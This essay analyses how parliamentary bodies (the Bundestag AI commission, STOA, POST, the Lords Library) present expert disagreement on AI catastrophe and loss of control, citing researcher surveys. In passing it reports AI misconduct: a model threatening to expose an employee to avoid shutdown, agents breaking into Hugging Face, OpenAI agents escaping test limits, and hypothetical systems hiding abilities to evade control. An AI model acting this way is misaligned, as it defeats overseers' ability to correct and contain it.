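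The commission split more widely over data. The majority wanted to preserve the balance that the EU's data protection law strikes between privacy and innovation. It proposed to clear up legal uncertainties partly through voluntary codes of conduct, which lawmakers would review after five years and replace with binding rules if necessary. It also asked whether deliberately re-identifying people from anonymised data should become a crime. Fourteen of the 38 members signed a minority opinion on this chapter and on the matching recommendations in the general report. Eight were members of parliament from the Christian Democratic CDU/CSU, which was the largest group in the Bundestag and led the government. Separate essays would have shown a lawmaker that the two sides disagreed, but the report also showed her that more than a third of the commission, including members from the chancellor's party,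 rejected the majority's proposal.

On data and funding, members mostly disagreed about what the state should do, and none of these disputes was about whether an event would happen. Compromise is a normal way to settle policy questions, but it suits factual disagreement less well. If one member thinks an event is impossible and another gives it a one in ten chance, both might accept the word "unlikely", but it doesn't show how far apart their estimates are.

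### What the commission wrote about human-level AI

The commission discussed human-level AI on page 50, in the chapter that clarifies terms. It wrote that no existing AI system comes even close to human abilities, that scientists dispute how close such systems could ever come, and that such a development is thought very unlikely in the short or medium term. The members said they therefore concentrated on "weak" AI systems that were already in use or seemed realistic within the next few years.

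The federal government had made the same distinction in its AI strategy. According to a Bundestag paper, the strategy describes "strong" AI as the idea that systems can match or even surpass people's intellectual abilities, and "weak" AI as methods for solving particular practical problems. Superintelligence would count as strong AI and so fall outside the commission's chosen subject.

The passage is a fairly accurate account of expert opinion in 2020. The surveys cited in the European Parliament's publication also put the likely date decades away, with wide disagreement. The commission told lawmakers that scientists were divided, whereas Giménez Barbat, in her foreword, had called the feared outcome science fiction. The commission also gave a reason for leaving the subject aside, and with two years and a mandate covering most of public life, it could not cover everything.

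The reason concerns only timing, however. If people would need decades to learn how to give a superintelligence safe goals, as Häggström argued, a distant date does not justify waiting. A lawmaker would also want to know what such a system might do, which the three sentences on human-level AI do not cover. The commission also did not name the people who thought the development very unlikely or say how many there were, although it had named Stowasser on a narrower question of workplace safety.

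Splitting AI into weak and strong also hides the cases in between. A system does not have to match people at everything to escape its makers' control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 needed skill at hacking and the freedom to act over many steps. Nobody could fairly blame the commission for not predicting them, but its two categories gave lawmakers no reason to watch for such a system.

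The members did examine how people can lose control of ordinary systems, though they used other terms for it. German courts must be able to review what the state does, and when an official has discretion, the judges need to know the reasons for the decision. Neural networks, which learn from data, did not reveal such reasons. The commission therefore concluded that, under existing law, authorities could not use a system for discretionary decisions as long as outsiders could not see how it worked.

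The commission also considered officials who keep the final say but rely on an AI system's recommendation. No law dealt with that case. Its members argued that the more often officials follow the recommendation, the more it burdens the citizen and the stronger the case for a law. They wanted research into how far such recommendations reduce officials' independence. The House of Lords Library later listed this kind of reliance as one route to passive loss of control. On this smaller-scale problem, the German report told lawmakers what to measure and how the result would affect the case for a law.

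Schröder later compared the report with 21 union demands and gave each a traffic-light rating. He judged 15 to be green, meaning that the commission agreed with the unions. These included a ban on autonomous weapons and the demand that AI be transparent and "demonstrably controllable at all times" (*nachweislich jederzeit beherrschbar*). A union representative could therefore be satisfied that the commission had supported control over AI. But the demand for controllability assumes that people can meet it, which is reasonable for present-day office software. Häggström and Bentley disagreed about whether that assumption holds for a system that surpasses its overseers.

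The working method made it harder for the question of superintelligence to come up. Members started from fields in which people already used AI, then collected the themes these fields shared. Discrimination and data protection come up in almost every field, so they were bound to enter the general report. Superintelligence had no field of use, so it could have entered only if members had raised it as a topic in its own right. The commission could, for instance, have asked a seventh group to start from possible harms and work back to the systems that might cause them. Members can also hand on a subject they find too large, as the work group did with social security. The commission then recommended a separate expert body on that subject for the next electoral term.

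A Bundestag paper from the current term has since cited tests in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional employee's private information to prevent its own shutdown. The paper treats this behavior as a sharp break with earlier expectations.

### Do the experts only speak for the parties that chose them?

The most serious objection to the format is that the parties pick the experts, so dissents will follow party lines and lawmakers will learn only what the parties already think. The signatures partly support this objection. Six experts joined the eight Christian Democrats in signing the minority opinion on data, and the executive summary presents it as the opinion of the CDU/CSU group. Butollo likewise signed with the two Left Party members. Röspel, a Social Democrat, and Schröder, a union expert, worked together on the reading edition after the report was finished.

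Röspel's own account adds to the suspicion. In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), a press release by the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, the Social Democrats' parliamentary group, he wrote that the members had debated, analysed and "sometimes also argued" for two years. He then listed the recommendations his side had achieved, such as more research on AI and jobs and a stronger say for employees. This sounds like a politician reporting on a negotiation, in which a sentence may stay in the report because somebody traded for it. Schröder and Röspel's reading edition, made so that unions could quote the report, is consistent with this.

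Defenders of the format have good answers to part of this criticism. An expert who signs with a party may already agree with it, because parties choose people who share their outlook. The Christian Democrats' dissent on data lists an expert, Sebastian Wieczorek, first. Readers can also easily see party influence in a signed opinion and discount it, but they cannot tell from an unsigned briefing who was consulted first or whose advice was ignored. And the dissents did not simply set the opposition against the government. The Social Democrats governed with the Christian Democrats but did not join their dissent from the report's chapter on data.

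Commission members can reasonably divide along party lines on data protection and public funding, because these are choices about values and parties exist to represent different answers to them. But whether current methods can lead to superintelligence does not depend on whether a voter prefers the Left or the Christian Democrats.

The reply is weakest for a view that no party has adopted. Such a view can go unheard without anyone suppressing it, because each group has only a few seats and will give them to people who help with the subjects it cares about, such as jobs or industry. The format does give unusual protection to a view once someone who holds it is on the commission, since one member is enough for a minority opinion. A single expert who took superintelligence seriously could have put several signed pages about it into an official Bundestag paper without persuading anyone else,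 but under the Bundestag's rules would first have needed a parliamentary group's nomination. If a national academy of sciences filled two or three of the seats, more such people might get in, though the parties would lose some influence.

### How the report does on the five tests

The report covers a wide range of views on work, data and public funding, but it has only a single clause on the dispute among scientists over human-level AI. Häggström and Bentley could both accept that clause as true, but neither would find his own position in it. A format that lets every member print a dissent can represent disagreement much better than this, as it did in the data chapter.

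Signed dissents are most useful for showing how much support each view has. A lawmaker can see that three members signed one minority opinion and 14 signed another, whereas four essays of equal length give no such count. However, the count measures support in a body that the parties assembled, so 14 signatures from 38 members do not mean that about a third of all specialists in data law agree. For human-level AI, the phrase "very unlikely" shows which way opinion leaned, but not how far. The commission could have printed figures from the surveys used in the European Parliament's essays two years earlier.

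The report explains some disagreements better than others. In the passages on employment and on officials who follow an AI's advice, members named the premise in dispute or the evidence that would settle the matter. In the passage on human-level AI, they recorded that scientists disagreed but not what they disagreed about. With one more sentence, on whether more data and computing power would be enough to reach human-level AI, lawmakers would have known what to watch for. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2020, would have been an example.

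The passage does not describe how severe the worst outcomes could be. "Very unlikely" refers to the arrival of human-level AI within a period the commission did not specify, but a lawmaker could easily read it as a low estimate of the danger itself. Without information about severity, she could not weigh a small chance against a very large loss, as Metzinger's rules in the 2018 collection call for. The omission fits the commission's decision to concentrate on near-term systems, so it is only weak evidence that negotiation itself removes extreme outcomes from reports, a question with its own body of research.

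The commission's framing was calmer than the evidence warranted. Its members wanted to reduce public fear as well as inform parliament. In the executive summary they complained that the term "AI" was emotionally charged and could set off exaggerated hopes and fears. In the ethics chapter they attributed unease about AI, and its reputation for being all-powerful, to poor transparency and a lack of information. That explanation does not address whether the fear is justified. They also hoped that ethical principles would help people accept the technology. Andreas Steier, a Christian Democrat on the commission, wrote that one of its aims had been to increase public understanding and acceptance of AI. As a sign of success he cited a Bitkom survey in which 68 per cent of people saw AI mainly as an opportunity, up from 48 per cent three years before. The earlier figure predates the commission, so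 its work can explain at most part of the rise. More importantly, a body that wants the public to feel better about AI has a reason to keep catastrophe out of its summary, even if none of its members intends to mislead.

Two sentences in the executive summary also make policy sound like fact. The commission wrote that stopping the spread of AI was "neither possible nor would it make sense". Experts can advise on whether stopping it is possible, but whether it makes sense is a political judgement. Elsewhere the commission called AI systems a powerful tool, "but ultimately just a tool". A few weeks earlier, its own work group had written that when people and AI systems work together, the machine can have part of the control over a situation and then takes on the role of an actor. The group had also called AI a paradigm shift. Röspel, who chaired the group, said in his press release on the day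 the report came out that AI was nothing other than "the next stage of digitisation".

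## The case for neutral briefings: POST notes and similar parliamentary summaries

The European Parliament's essays and the Bundestag's report were written by people with positions to defend. Neutral briefings come from parliamentary staff who serve members of every party, recommend nothing, and write for readers with little time. The House of Lords Library estimates that its January 2026 briefing on loss of control takes 15 minutes to read, a small fraction of the time the Bundestag's report would take.

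Outside specialists also read a POST text before publication, and one of them would probably have queried Bentley's claim about testing. Because the staff recommend no policy, a minister who wants no new AI law and a backbencher who wants to ban superintelligence can both quote the same text without endorsing each other's programme.

Other parliaments use POST's work too. In SPICe Spotlight's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the Scottish Parliament's research staff referred readers to POST's "comprehensive explainer" on AI. This praise comes from fellow professionals, so it is weaker evidence that politicians of different parties trust POST.

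### An adviser who widens the choice

The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. called this kind of adviser an "honest broker" in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. He imagined a visitor who asks where to eat in an unfamiliar town. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to one restaurant, and a "science arbiter" answers the visitor's factual questions. An honest broker hands over a guide to all the restaurants, so the visitor can choose by taste and budget. In politics, the honest broker explains the available policies, sometimes adds one nobody had considered, and leaves the decision to elected members.

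Pielke thought the role mattered most where facts are very uncertain or people's values conflict, and AI catastrophe involves both. He expected a group of specialists with different views to fill it better than one person. He had no objection to advisers who argue openly for a policy, but he warned against "stealth issue advocacy", in which someone claims to present only the science while steering the listener towards one option.

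The last part of the Lords Library's briefing came close to honest brokering. It set out ControlAI's call for a ban alongside smaller steps proposed by three other organisations, which gave peers several options to choose from. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, wanted compulsory testing before release and powers for regulators to intervene. RAND, a US research organisation that the government had commissioned, wanted developers to prepare rapid containment measures. The Centre for AI Safety, a US non-profit, proposed making cloud companies liable for escaped AI systems that run on their machines.

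Yet all four organisations want governments to do more. The Library described the existing approach, in which regulators apply current law, as government policy, but quoted nobody who defends that approach as the right answer to loss of control. Its range of views, like the list of restaurants given to Pielke's visitor, therefore left out the case for governments doing no more.

### How POST makes a note

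POST's board approves the subject of each note. POST then announces the project on its website, so members and specialists can see what is coming. By December 2023, for example, it had announced notes on the policy implications of AI and on AI in education.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in *Science in Parliament*, the POST adviser Devyani Gajjar explained that POST had produced its recent AI reports through three-month fellowships. Fellows learn to write "with balance and impartiality" and get to know people in Parliament who matter for their subject. They review the literature and interview people with a stake in it, and outside readers then comment on the draft.

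POST names the people who helped with its notes. For the note on policy implications, it thanked 19 individuals and an education body. The individuals included academics and people from the civil liberties group Liberty, the Trades Union Congress, Mozilla and Google DeepMind. Asterisks mark eight of the 19, along with members of POST's own board, as external reviewers. Readers can therefore see that a trade unionist and a Google employee both contributed, but not what either of them said.

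POST also prints its references and the name of an adviser to contact, and it corrects factual errors that readers report. It warns that it may not update a briefing after publication.

### What POST has told members about catastrophe

Until late 2023, POST mostly wrote about AI one field at a time. Its general explainer, Gajjar's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), came out on 14 December, six weeks after the UK hosted a summit on AI safety. Gajjar cited eight earlier POST notes by number, for subjects such as healthcare, freight, weapons, quantum computing and data skills, but none as a source on superintelligence or extinction. For "potential existential risks" she referred readers to a note that POST had not yet published. POST therefore appears to have written nothing substantial about AI catastrophe before 2023, though the reference list alone does not prove this.

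The phrase "potential existential risks" occurs twice in the explainer's 39 pages. It first appears as the third of nine harms in a bulleted list, between false information and data security. A footnote defines such risks as ones that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The second use is in a passage on systems so complex that nobody can tell how they produced an output. Neither passage explains how AI could cause such a disaster. The second could have done so in a clause, by noting that people who cannot see how a system works also cannot tell whether it is pursuing the goal they gave it. The overview, where Gajjar listed eight groups of concerns, does not mention extinction.

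The UK Parliament's *Policy implications of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the note Gajjar had promised, appeared on 9 January 2024. In its key points, POST listed implications for security, privacy, transparency, liability, labour rights, intellectual property, disinformation and democracy. It also reported that some people wanted compulsory impact assessments, bans on certain uses of AI, and a right to human intervention. The key points do not mention superintelligence, loss of control or extinction, so a member who followed Gajjar's reference to learn about such risks and read only the key points would have found nothing about them.

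Later in January 2024, POST issued a glossary to accompany the explainer, the policy note and the note on education. In an online article from the same year, POST began by asking about the "known effects of AI so far", which excluded speculative risks from the start. The article covered hiring, healthcare, policing and copyright. POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* covers job opportunities and working conditions.

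In January 2026 the Lords Library listed further reading for peers about to debate loss of control. The only POST item was the two-year-old glossary. If POST had published a note on the subject by then, the Library would almost certainly have included it.

### Two passages, sentence by sentence

Gajjar discussed superintelligence in five sentences near the end of the explainer. In the first, she wrote that experts have "varying opinions on if, how and when" artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are achievable. This is accurate, and it separates whether these systems are possible from when they might arrive. But she named no expert there and did not address whether they would be dangerous, which Häggström and Pinker disagreed about.

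An appendix to the explainer defines superintelligence as a theoretical AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in most domains. Its footnote cites the survey by Müller and Bostrom from which Häggström had taken his evidence in 2018. The survey also includes figures on when experts expected such systems, but POST used it only for the definition.

The next three sentences are about existing systems. Gajjar reported Microsoft's claim that some new language models have more general intelligence than earlier ones, and noted that others dispute it. According to some experts, she added, human intelligence and current AI are too different to compare, since AI cannot learn abstract concepts. She named Microsoft as the source of the claim, but members would also have wanted to know that it was a major investor in OpenAI, which had made the model in question. She did not name the critics in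 the text, and the footnotes for them lead to a *New York Times* article, a Goldman Sachs report and a paper on the relationship between human and artificial intelligence. Still, members could follow up the critics' argument, because a system that did learn abstract concepts would weaken it.

According to the last sentence, the risks and opportunities of future AI depend on its capabilities, how people use it, geopolitics, access, ownership, safety measures and public attitudes. Nearly the same list would apply to nuclear power. Gajjar took it from the UK government's 2023 paper on frontier AI, but left out what that paper reported about whether an existential threat could be ruled out and how likely experts thought one was.

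She reused the sentence in her 2024 article, this time about AI in general, and POST ended its online article with a similar one. Both later versions leave out capabilities, the factor that the fear of losing control depends on most, since a system can evade people only if it has the capabilities to.

The Lords Library was answering a question about this specific risk, and its passage is much better. It began with the point experts agree on, that current systems cannot undermine human control. It then quoted the *International AI safety report*, which found "rudimentary versions" of some of the abilities needed to do so, and the government's AI Security Institute, which had reported in December 2025 that some of these abilities were improving. It added that nobody knows how quickly they will advance or whether AI systems would use them, and concluded that experts therefore disagree about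 "when, if ever," active loss of control will become a significant risk.

That final sentence has no footnote. The sources cited around it are the international report, which Bengio chaired, the institute, and the government's 2023 paper. The Library did not name any of them as a party to the disagreement or give numbers, so a peer could not tell whether half the field or only a few people held the "if ever" view.

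The words "when, if ever" also group people who think the danger is decades away with people who think it will never come. "Significant" could refer to how probable the event is or how bad it would be. The sentence covers only active loss of control. The Library did not say how likely passive loss of control is, although people can stop supervising a system without any advance in what it can do.

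The Library did give reasons in the preceding sentence. Whether AI will gain the necessary abilities and whether it would use them are separate questions, and researchers can test for both. A system might be able to evade its overseers and never try, or might try and fail. But two experts who lack the same evidence need not disagree, since both could answer that they don't know. Experts disagree because they fill the gap with different assumptions, as Häggström and Pinker did about a machine's goals. The Library mentioned neither man's argument.

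The Library reported "debate" over whether superintelligent systems could present existential risks. Its footnote cites Andrea Miotti, whose article in *Time* the Library also cited for ControlAI's proposed ban, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who argued in *The Economist* on behalf of a group of experts that the fears were overdone. The text should have told peers that the two sides, as the Library presented them, were a campaign group and a scientist employed by an AI company.

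The briefing was also written quickly. On 16 October 2025 the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, warned about AI systems evading human control, and twelve weeks later peers debated the subject with the Library's briefing in hand. The Bundestag's commission took more than two years. But the briefing soon went out of date. On 4 September 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked the minister for an update because "several OpenAI agents escaped the test limits" in July. A member still relying on the January briefing in September would have read nothing about the incident.

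### One office, two formats

STOA presented the dispute both through opposing essays and through a briefing. Boucher, who had introduced the four essays, wrote the briefing, *Why artificial intelligence matters*, between October 2018 and March 2019. It divides its eight pages between AI already in use and developments that "may never happen".

One advantage of the briefing over the essays is that Boucher applied the same standard to hopes and fears. He wrote that there is an immense gap between existing technology and either a machine that turns the world into paper clips or an AI that makes everyone healthier, wealthier and happier. He called the first a "scare story" and the second a "marketing story", and pointed out that technical and commercial people who complain about gloomy scenarios often produce the rosy ones. The 2018 foreword had been sceptical only about the fears.

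Boucher also connected remote dangers to present ones. An Air France crash killed 228 people in 2009, partly because the pilots had come to rely on automated controls and could not take over smoothly when these malfunctioned. He feared that society might similarly come to depend on algorithms until people find it hard to overrule them. This would be a passive loss of control, which does not require superintelligence.

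Boucher was more careful about public opinion than the Bundestag's commission, which later attributed unease about AI partly to a lack of information. He wrote that researchers had repeatedly criticised this explanation, because people usually oppose a technology when they have no control over its outcomes. He added that publicity that leaves out the drawbacks makes people more distrustful.

Boucher left out who disagreed with whom. The briefing named one critic of the field, Harry Collins, who argues in *Artifictional Intelligence* that AI researchers promise too much, and nobody who fears a catastrophe. It described the paper-clip machine but not the theory of intermediate goals, which was Häggström's reason for taking that scenario seriously. Another of Boucher's scenarios involved systems with "advanced minds and forms of consciousness" that develop their own goals and hide their abilities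 until nobody can stop them. Häggström's argument does not depend on consciousness, so a reader who doubts that machines can be conscious might reject the whole worry for an irrelevant reason.

Boucher's 2019 briefing also left out the surveys that three of the essayists had cited, and it called the extreme future "unlikely" without citing any. He was entitled to that opinion, and a disclaimer on the last page makes him solely responsible for the content. But a member who read in the 2018 essays that the danger was a fantasy could also read Häggström's opposing case, while the 2019 briefing put the sceptical judgement on its first page with no opposing case.

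Another of Boucher's assumptions needed a counterargument. He wrote that if AI development brought only bad news, nobody would develop it and its challenges would not be worth discussing. That is true of a technology that harms its makers and everyone else alike. But firms may still develop a harmful technology if they collect the profits while the public bears the risk, or if each expects a rival to develop it anyway.

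### Does neutral wording hide the choices?

An unsigned or impartial text can mislead by omission, and readers are less likely to look for bias in it than in an essay by Bentley. This objection is serious because writers choose what to include before they produce the sentences that reviewers check for balance.

In the explainer, Gajjar gave nine concerns their own headings, including the supply of computer chips and the working conditions of people who label data, but not loss of control. She put the dispute over superintelligence under "Perceptions of AI", directly after surveys of public opinion. Lack of space can't explain this, because the explainer is 39 pages long and covers the technical problems of marking AI-generated text with a hidden signal.

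The people POST consulted may be part of the explanation. Gajjar thanked 11 named people, nine of them reviewers. They came from universities, the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British Computer Society and a government office. Neither this list nor the one for the policy note includes anyone from an organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk, although the explainer took its definition of existential risk from such a centre at Cambridge. POST may have approached people who declined. Even so, the reviewers were more likely to catch an error about copyright or data protection than to question why a subject had been left out.

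Two 2024 articles in *Science in Parliament* show how a signed article can give members an argument that a summary leaves out. Gajjar's summary, published in spring, covered discrimination, inaccurate output, false information and the economy. In the autumn issue, Brauner (2024) called autonomous AI a "particularly urgent issue". He pointed out that people had quickly adapted GPT-4, which could not act on its own, to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments, and he warned that more advanced systems might pursue undesirable goals.

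POST can reasonably reply that every author has to select, and that a general introduction to AI should give most of its space to harms that people already suffer and laws that already apply. Unlike Boucher's 2019 briefing, POST's also lists its references and the people who helped with it. Anyone can use these to see what the author left out, as with the survey behind the definition of superintelligence. Members can also correct the selection by asking a different question, as Lord Fairfax did when he secured the January 2026 debate.

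This reply has limits. A member with 15 minutes to spare will not look up reference 166, though a specialist may. She also can't ask about a risk she has never heard of, and a general introduction is where she might be expected to hear of it. The reply does refute the stronger charge, that neutral briefings are a cover for advocacy. If they were, their omissions should all favour one side. POST left out the people who fear catastrophe, while the Lords Library, in its list of proposals, left out those who think no new rules are needed. In both cases the contents seem to have followed from the question the staff set out to answer and the people and organisations they turned to. Inviting a critic from each side to review the list of contents before drafting begins would fix much of this with little extra work.

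### How the briefings do on the five tests

The Lords Library covered the widest range of views, including both the fear of an existential threat and the finding that current systems are under control, though it named the sceptics on superintelligence only in a footnote. Gajjar explained the sceptics' reasoning but not why others were worried. Boucher described several frightening scenarios, but not in a form that Häggström would have accepted.

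All three briefings do badly at showing how many experts hold each view. "Some experts", the phrase neutral writers use most, could mean two people or two thousand. The Library did better when it wrote that experts "agree" about current systems, since readers then know that the dispute is about the future. But its only indication of how many experts worry about that future was a remark by a minister, Kanishka Narayan, that "many experts" take the risk seriously. A parliamentary researcher who cites a survey in the footnotes can be expected to give numbers, even if an essayist can't.

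The Library explained the disagreement by naming the two things nobody knows. Boucher explained his own scepticism, writing that extreme scenarios would need "immense paradigm shifts" and that improvements to existing methods would probably fall short. A member could check that premise against later developments, and the progress of language models since 2019 has weakened it. Gajjar's point about abstract concepts could be checked in the same way, but it concerns current systems, not what would make a future one dangerous.

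Of the three, Boucher wrote most clearly about unlikely but severe outcomes. He argued that some impacts are so serious that even a very small chance of them demands "at least some reflection", a point Metzinger had left to the end of his 2018 essay. The Library described how bad the outcome could be, for instance if an AI gained control of weapons or financial systems, and said that the likelihood was uncertain. Gajjar defined existential risk in a footnote and did not indicate how likely it was.

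The explainer and the 2019 briefing both lean towards reassurance, the explainer through its heading "Perceptions" and the briefing through the word "unlikely" in its opening lines. The Library handled framing best. Lord Fairfax's question to the government quoted a single phrase from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The Library printed the rest of the passage, in which McCallum said that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and that it would be "reckless" to ignore the potential for harm. In the debate, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, Lord Fairfax spoke of extinction and of a window of perhaps five years to act. Peers who had read the briefing could compare his warning with McCallum's full statement.

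## Does equal space misstate how expert opinion is divided?

All three formats left lawmakers unsure how many experts hold each view, but this problem is most obvious with opposing essays. If most specialists are on one side, essays of equal length mislead a member even if every sentence is true. Defenders of the essays can answer that this objection is persuasive because of the example of climate change, where nearly all specialists agree that people are warming the planet. Nobody knows how expert opinion on AI catastrophe divides, they can argue, so equal space cannot misstate it.

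Researchers have tested both arguments. Psychologists have studied what people conclude when two experts disagree, and survey teams have asked AI researchers about catastrophe since 2016.

### What readers infer from two opposing experts

The charge of false balance became well known through research on climate reporting. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers. In just over half of the articles they sampled, journalists gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were causing the warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Researchers who later counted scientific papers found that about 97 per cent supported the first view. But the Boykoffs studied what newspapers printed, so their results can't show what readers concluded.

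In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed all participants a table of how many experts took each position. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side, and he told them how he had picked the two experts. These participants therefore had enough information to ignore the comments and rely on the table.

In his first three experiments the experts were film critics. Nearly 800 Americans, recruited online, estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films, five that critics had mostly praised and five that had divided them. People who saw the counts and also read the most positive and most negative review of each film distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film than people who saw only the counts. The difference was modest, at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, and was largest in the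 experiment that made people rate each excerpt before answering.

The fourth experiment is closer to a parliament's problem. Koehler showed each of 402 people one of four statements that a panel of leading American economists had voted on. The economists largely agreed on two of them. For instance, 93 per cent thought a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. They were divided on the other two, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed). A pair of opposing comments made people see much less agreement on the statements where the economists largely agreed, but hardly changed their view of the other two. It also made them less willing to say that the economists agreed enough on the first two to guide government policy.

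The harm from equal space therefore depends on how lopsided opinion is. A collection of opposing essays does little harm if AI researchers are as divided as economists were over the minimum wage, but a lot if nearly all of them are on one side. In that case, Koehler's results suggest that printing a survey next to the essays would undo only part of the harm.

Koehler's participants earned 25 cents for about five minutes' work and read comments of a sentence or two, whereas a member of parliament might read eight pages of argument. A long essay could make the writer's view seem more common, or give the reader grounds for rejecting it. Koehler did not test scientific subjects, and he described the results of earlier studies of news articles as mixed. In one, readers of "balanced" articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism thought experts disagreed more than they did. In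 another, quoting a dissenting expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed to readers. In a third, pairs of conflicting articles made one issue seem more uncertain and another less so. Northwestern University (2022) has since reported a study in which two-sided coverage led people to doubt the consensus on climate change.

Some studies have found that telling people how many scientists agree does not change their own views. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* cites a partial replication from 2017 in which such messages failed to change people's beliefs about climate change, and another study in which they did not increase support for climate policy. These results are compatible with Koehler's, because he asked people what the experts thought, while these studies asked people what they thought themselves. A headcount might therefore correct a member's picture of expert opinion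 without changing her vote, but it would still make the account more faithful.

### What AI researchers have told the surveys

The defenders' claim that nobody knows how opinion is divided was already too strong in 2018. Three of the four essayists cited the 2017 survey paper by Grace and colleagues for its dates, but the researchers had also asked respondents about danger. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that every round, including the first in 2016, has found a median probability of at least 5 per cent for human extinction or something similar.

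In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15 per cent) replied. The team randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the question about catastrophe. The most general version asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for that version. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

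In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on that round, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. A collection that invites "an optimist" and "a pessimist" would hide people like them, who may be the largest group in the field.

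Researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10 per cent), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median for the general question had risen to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions combined, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

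By this measure, AI researchers look more like economists on the minimum wage than economists on carbon taxes. Roughly half of those who answered put the danger at one in ten or more, so pairing a worried essay with an unworried one represents the field tolerably well. But Bentley ruled superintelligence out altogether, and a survey published in autumn 2026 suggests that few researchers would go so far. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 3.9 per cent of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews thought people can never build a system that matches a well-educated person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The sample is small, and more researchers may doubt superintelligence, which is a more demanding idea. Opinion may also have shifted since 2018. Even so, one essay in four probably overstated how common outright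 denial is. Anyone who gives a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance could accept Häggström's case for preparing.

### How far to trust the surveys

A common complaint is that the surveys exaggerate the risk, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, about the 2023 round. People who fear a catastrophe may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when extinction came up. Its best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, a group that would not include campaigners.

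AI Impacts is defending its own work here, and nobody knows what the 85 to 90 per cent who did not reply would have said. Its reply also raises a doubt about the answers it did receive. If people who have barely thought about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, part of the "expert opinion" is a first guess by specialists in a neighbouring problem. Researchers unused to probabilities might also write 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. It defends them as a disproof of the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they are strong evidence against that belief. Portfolio adds that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the places where the survey finds its names.

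Researchers' answers also change with the wording of the question. In the latest round, they gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. These dates are hard to reconcile, since occupations are made up of tasks, and the survey's organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap. A lawmaker who sees only one of the dates may not realise that it partly reflects the wording of the question.

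A similar problem affects counts of worried experts. In the AI Impacts survey, 46 per cent thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 per cent for false information such as deepfakes. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is apparently the survey that AI Impacts criticises for its 4 per cent response rate. A researcher could consistently give extinction a 10 per cent chance, call it a serious concern, and still name something else as the main one. An author can therefore make the worried look like a fringe by quoting the 3 per cent, or like half the field by quoting the 51 per cent.

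Equal space would have been almost exactly right on one question in the survey. Researchers were asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34 per cent chose a faster pace than today's, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. That question is partly about values and policy, and parliaments already know how to hear both sides on those.

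### One field, several pictures

In October 2025 The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). All five worked at Australian institutions, in subjects ranging from computational intelligence to digital ethics. Other sites republished the piece and presented the result differently. Startup Daily's *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025) reported that "60% said no", while the web address of a New Zealand copy describes two out of five experts as saying that AI will kill us all.

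Giving three people's answers as a percentage makes them look like a poll result. Even if The Conversation had chosen its five experts at random from a large field, two yeses would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A yes-or-no question can also put researchers who give the same estimate into opposite camps, since one may think a 5 per cent chance of extinction is clearly a risk and another may think it too small to count as one. The 2018 essays were better in this respect because each author had room to explain what he was claiming.

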